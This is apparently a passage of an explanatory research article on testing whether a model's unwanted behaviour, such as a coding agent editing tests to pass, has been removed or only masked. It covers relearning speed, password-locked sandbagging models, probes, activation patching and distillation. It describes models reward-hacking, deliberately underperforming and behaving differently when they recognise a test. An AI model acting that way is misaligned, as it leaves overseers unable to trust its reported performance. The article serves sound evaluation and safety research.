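Real models may combine the two processes, and how they respond to different wordings gives some evidence of which one dominates. A model that acts on an instruction's meaning should respond differently when that meaning is reversed. The inoculated models that adopted the Hitler persona after reading "Never adopt any unexpected characters" were apparently responding to the instruction's familiar words rather than its meaning.

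GPT-5 responded more like a model that uses the meaning of its prompt. In Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, its cheating almost disappeared when the prompt also told it to stop and report faulty tests. This instruction gave it another acceptable way to finish the task, so reporting may have become a better choice than cheating. But GPT-5 may also have had a strong trained habit of following explicit procedures, which would produce the same result.

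The ban in the GRPO experiment gave Qwen3-4B no such alternative. It also didn't define reward hacking, so the model may not have connected the term with writing its own test function. Testing a ban that named the function would show whether the model had misunderstood the instruction or its training to hack was stronger than the instruction.

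## How can one test whether a behaviour has really been removed?

A low rate of the behaviour doesn't show whether it has been removed or only masked. Developers can test this better by measuring how quickly the model relearns the behaviour, and by checking whether a few examples bring it back, whether it appears in contexts they did not train on, and whether its source is still present in the network's activations.

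Any of these tests can give a false alarm, suggesting that the source of the behaviour survives when it is gone, or miss a source that survives. Most of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, where researchers usually try to remove knowledge, such as facts about dangerous viruses, rather than a tendency to act. The results therefore apply to reward-trained actions only by analogy.

### Relearning speed and the matched control

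Suppose developers have trained a coding agent to stop editing tests. They then return it to an environment that rewards such edits, and after 40 training steps it edits the tests on half of its tasks. A matched agent that never had the habit needs 400 steps to reach the same rate. The treated agent's relearning advantage is 400/40, or tenfold, which is good evidence that traces of the habit remained after treatment. If the matched agent also needs only 40 steps, the habit's return shows only that it is easy to learn.

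The matched agent needs the same general training as the treated one. A language model that had never worked as an agent might need 360 steps to learn to open files and run commands, and another 40 to learn to edit tests, for a total of 400. The treated agent would already have the general skills, so it would need only 40 steps even if it had lost the habit completely, and its tenfold advantage could be mistaken for a remnant of the habit.

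Ideally, the matched agent also goes through the suppression training, because that training might slow relearning in any model. If it would raise a clean agent's relearning time from 40 steps to 400, a treated agent that needs only 40 has a large advantage. Comparing it with a clean agent that skipped the suppression training wouldn't show this, because both would take 40 steps. Developers could make a suitable control by going back to the model from before reward training and repeating every stage with test files that the agent can't change.

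*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) identifies the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with relearning time as a test. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, used a model retrained without the unwanted images as its baseline. After 50 updates on 20 examples, every unlearned model of handwritten digits had recovered less than the retrained model, while every unlearned model of faces had recovered more. The face models' faster recovery suggests masking, but the digit models' slower recovery doesn't prove removal.

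A model can relearn a behaviour slowly even though the source of the behaviour is intact, as happened with the simplest rules in the grammar experiments. GRPO can't reinforce test edits that never appear in the agent's attempts, so supervised training on examples of them may be a fairer test. Comparing models with similar starting rates also helps, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does with unlearning methods.

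Developers can also slow relearning deliberately. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes the delay a goal, which a method could in principle meet by making the network hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested a model with this kind of defence. By trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. Testers therefore learn more from the fastest relearning time across several settings than from the time in one setting.

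### A few demonstrations

An elicitation test uses so little training that it should reveal an ability without teaching it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. On programming problems without the password, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

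On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations in one subject also recovered hidden performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

These abilities may have been unusually easy to recover because fine-tuning had taught the models to hide them. In a toy task, small networks that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks that learned it later, though the number was still small.

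Training by reward was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability, but on hard maths problems the locked model produced too few correct answers to reinforce, so a developer who relied on reward alone would have missed the maths ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) confirms the main result. A red team tasked with deceiving the testers fine-tuned five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions. Training on one correct demonstration consistently restored those models' full performance, while changes to the prompt did so unreliably. But the training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so this test can produce false alarms.

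A false alarm is more likely with a coding agent, because a transcript of a test edit shows it what to do. The matched agent should therefore train on the same transcript. Developers could also show both agents a different hack, such as hard-coding an expected answer, and check whether test edits return. Both agents might learn a general lesson about cheating, so the evidence would again be the difference between them.

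### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger used a similar idea to test for knowledge. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model would have learned that date instead, but its weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

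To approximate this, they divided unrelated facts into five parts, retrained the unlearned model on four, and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when one event happened barely helps to date another, so better answers on the fifth part must come from knowledge the model still had after unlearning. Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing.

All three unlearning methods failed to remove knowledge from the model's original training. After the unlearned models and the original model received the same retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original. This ratio would be well above zero even if the knowledge were gone, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, complete removal would give a ratio of about 31%.

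The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had ratios below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays could score up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew almost all of them, these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger warn that experiments on fine-tuned knowledge can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Experiments on model organisms whose faults come from a short round of fine-tuning could have the same problem.

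This test can miss knowledge if the network hides each fact in a different place, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. In one check, the researchers stored birthdays in the first half of a network's layers and trained only the second half to hide some of them. Retraining still raised accuracy from 35% to 83%, but the test might fail if the facts were hidden in a more scattered way. The method also can't test for skills such as coding or tendencies such as editing tests, because these don't divide into unrelated facts.

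Later studies have refined these findings without overturning them. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that pushing a model's outputs away from the unwanted answers generally gives better resistance to retraining on the same subject, while disrupting its internal representations gives better resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. A developer who tests against only one kind of retraining could therefore choose the wrong method.

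*BLUR* (2025) reports that, for all three unlearning methods it tested, retraining raised scores on the material the models had supposedly forgotten, even when the new text had little to do with that material. Meaningless filler text could also raise scores slightly. Because the score measures overlap with the original model's answers, part of the rise may come from a damaged model regaining fluency rather than knowledge.

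### Contexts that training did not cover

Changing the context is the easiest test because it requires no retraining. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Those researchers had asked the model to continue passages about the books and had GPT-4 judge how much knowledge the continuations revealed. By this measure, the model's familiarity had fallen by 77%.

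Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead. The gap between the original model and the treated one was much smaller when the questions offered two answers, and the treated model did slightly better on questions that needed a short written answer. Its training had replaced terms from the books with generic ones, so it had learned to avoid the original terms when continuing a story, but it could still pick the right answer to a question.

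The treated model's familiarity with the books also rose when the prompt contained a summary of them or an attempt to bypass its training. It stayed low in Spanish and Russian, but the original model did poorly in those languages too, so the low scores are weak evidence of forgetting.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearned material by up to 1,750%. That percentage is so large partly because the starting accuracy was low. A 1,750% increase multiplies accuracy by 18.5, so the starting accuracy can't have been above 5.4%.

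The more recent *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each method by its worst case, the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of attacks achieves. This makes surviving knowledge less likely to be missed, but lucky guesses can be mistaken for it. On 100 questions with four options, a model that only guesses scores 25% on average. If 20 prompts each produce an independent set of guesses, the best of them will score about 33%. Developers can avoid this false alarm by testing the matched model with the same prompts, or by retesting the most successful prompt on new questions.

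No set of prompts covers every context, and question-and-answer tests cover an especially narrow range of an agent's contexts. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, notes that methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that such tests are enough to detect remaining knowledge. For the coding agent, held-out contexts should include long tasks, unfamiliar repositories and the file layout of its original training. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which weakens all behavioural evidence.

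### Reading and replacing activations

A probe is a small classifier used to detect information in a network's activations. Lynch and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answers to easy Harry Potter questions, and the probes worked as well on the treated model as on the original. The treated model still contained the information, although it no longer readily produced it in its answers.

Probes can give a false alarm by finding information the model no longer uses, and they can miss information that a more complex part of the network could still use. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on models treated with RMU, which scrambles activations on harmful subjects, even though people can still extract the knowledge from these models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a stronger demonstration by Łucki and colleagues, in which adjusting a model's activations, without changing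 its weights, raised its score on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

A probe that scores well below chance can be a sign of masking. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that after one common unlearning method, the accuracy of a probe reading the model's internals fell to about 20%, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing the probe's answers would make them right about 80% of the time. If the model had really lost the information, the probe should score close to 50%.

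Activation patching goes further by testing whether a network can still use the information. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compares three models: the original, the unlearned model, and a reference model that never trained on the unwanted facts. The method runs a question through the original model and replaces its activations at one layer with those of another model.

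In one example, the answer was "historical fiction". The log-probability of this answer fell by 1.299 with the reference model's layer 13 activations, which lacked the fact, but by only 0.299 with the unlearned model's. The ratio of the two drops is 0.23, so unlearning had erased about 23% of what that layer contributed. A weighted average of this ratio over the layers that matter gives a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (knowledge reduced to the reference model's level). This example scored 0.21.

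A simpler method, the logit lens, reads each layer through the model's normal output stage. It gave the same example a score of 0.80, which would suggest that most of the knowledge had been removed. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the output stage could no longer read it directly, though the original model's later layers still could.

Researchers can check such measurements on models whose training history they know. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on facts about invented authors and 30 without those facts, then tested how well 12 measures separated the two groups. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same test to models that also process images. When Lee, Kim and Jo tested 20 measures this way, activation patching ranked a randomly chosen pair of models correctly 97% of the time, compared with 65% for a measure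 of the overall similarity of two networks' activations.

These results come from a small model and short facts that it learned by fine-tuning. To adapt the method to the coding agent, developers could copy activations from the treated agent into the agent from before suppression and check whether that earlier agent still edits tests. They would also need a matched agent to supply the baseline. Editing a test takes a long sequence of actions, so it is uncertain how well this would work.

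### Training a fresh network on the outputs

If the source of a suppressed behaviour can survive intact in the weights, developers could start again with new weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student learns a teacher's suppressed abilities along with its visible behaviour.

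Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In another experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In both cases, they also trained a model without the unwanted material, called an oracle.

After the original model was fine-tuned until its outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's, including on the unwanted material, it still relearned that material much faster than the oracle did. A randomly initialised student trained to match the same outputs relearned it at about the oracle's speed.

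The oracle isn't available in practice, so the researchers next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. These teachers relearned quickly, but their students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. This is probably because the student never receives the teacher's weights. It has to learn whatever it needs to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and it has little need to represent Korean if the teacher no longer produces it.

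Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but also more costly to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

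The results were weaker on a 2-billion-parameter model and questions about hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

Distillation also depends on a good teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that when aggressive unlearning had badly damaged the teacher, distillation produced poor forgetting and damaged the student's general knowledge too.

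None of these experiments removed a behaviour learned through reward. If a teacher model still edits tests when a prompt contains certain cues, and those cues appear in the distillation data, the student model can learn to do the same. If the cues never appear, the student may not learn the behaviour, but developers would still have to test for it.

### What to report before claiming removal

A developer who claims to have removed a behaviour should report four comparisons between the treated agent and a matched one:

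| Test | What to report for both agents | Evidence that the source survives |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Steps needed to regain the behaviour, from similar starting rates and at the fastest of several learning rates | The treated agent needs fewer steps |
| Elicitation | Rate of the behaviour after a few demonstrations of it, and after demonstrations of related behaviours | The behaviour returns more strongly in the treated agent |
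| Held-out contexts | Highest rate in any context, confirmed on new tasks | The treated agent has a higher rate |
| Internal test | Effect of copying each agent's activations into the agent as it was before treatment | The treated agent's activations preserve more of the behaviour |

The report should also include performance on ordinary tasks, to rule out general damage to the agent. Each comparison needs several training runs, because relearning times can vary widely by chance. Developers who can't train a matched agent can still report how rare the behaviour is and how much retraining it withstands, but they should describe the result as suppression.
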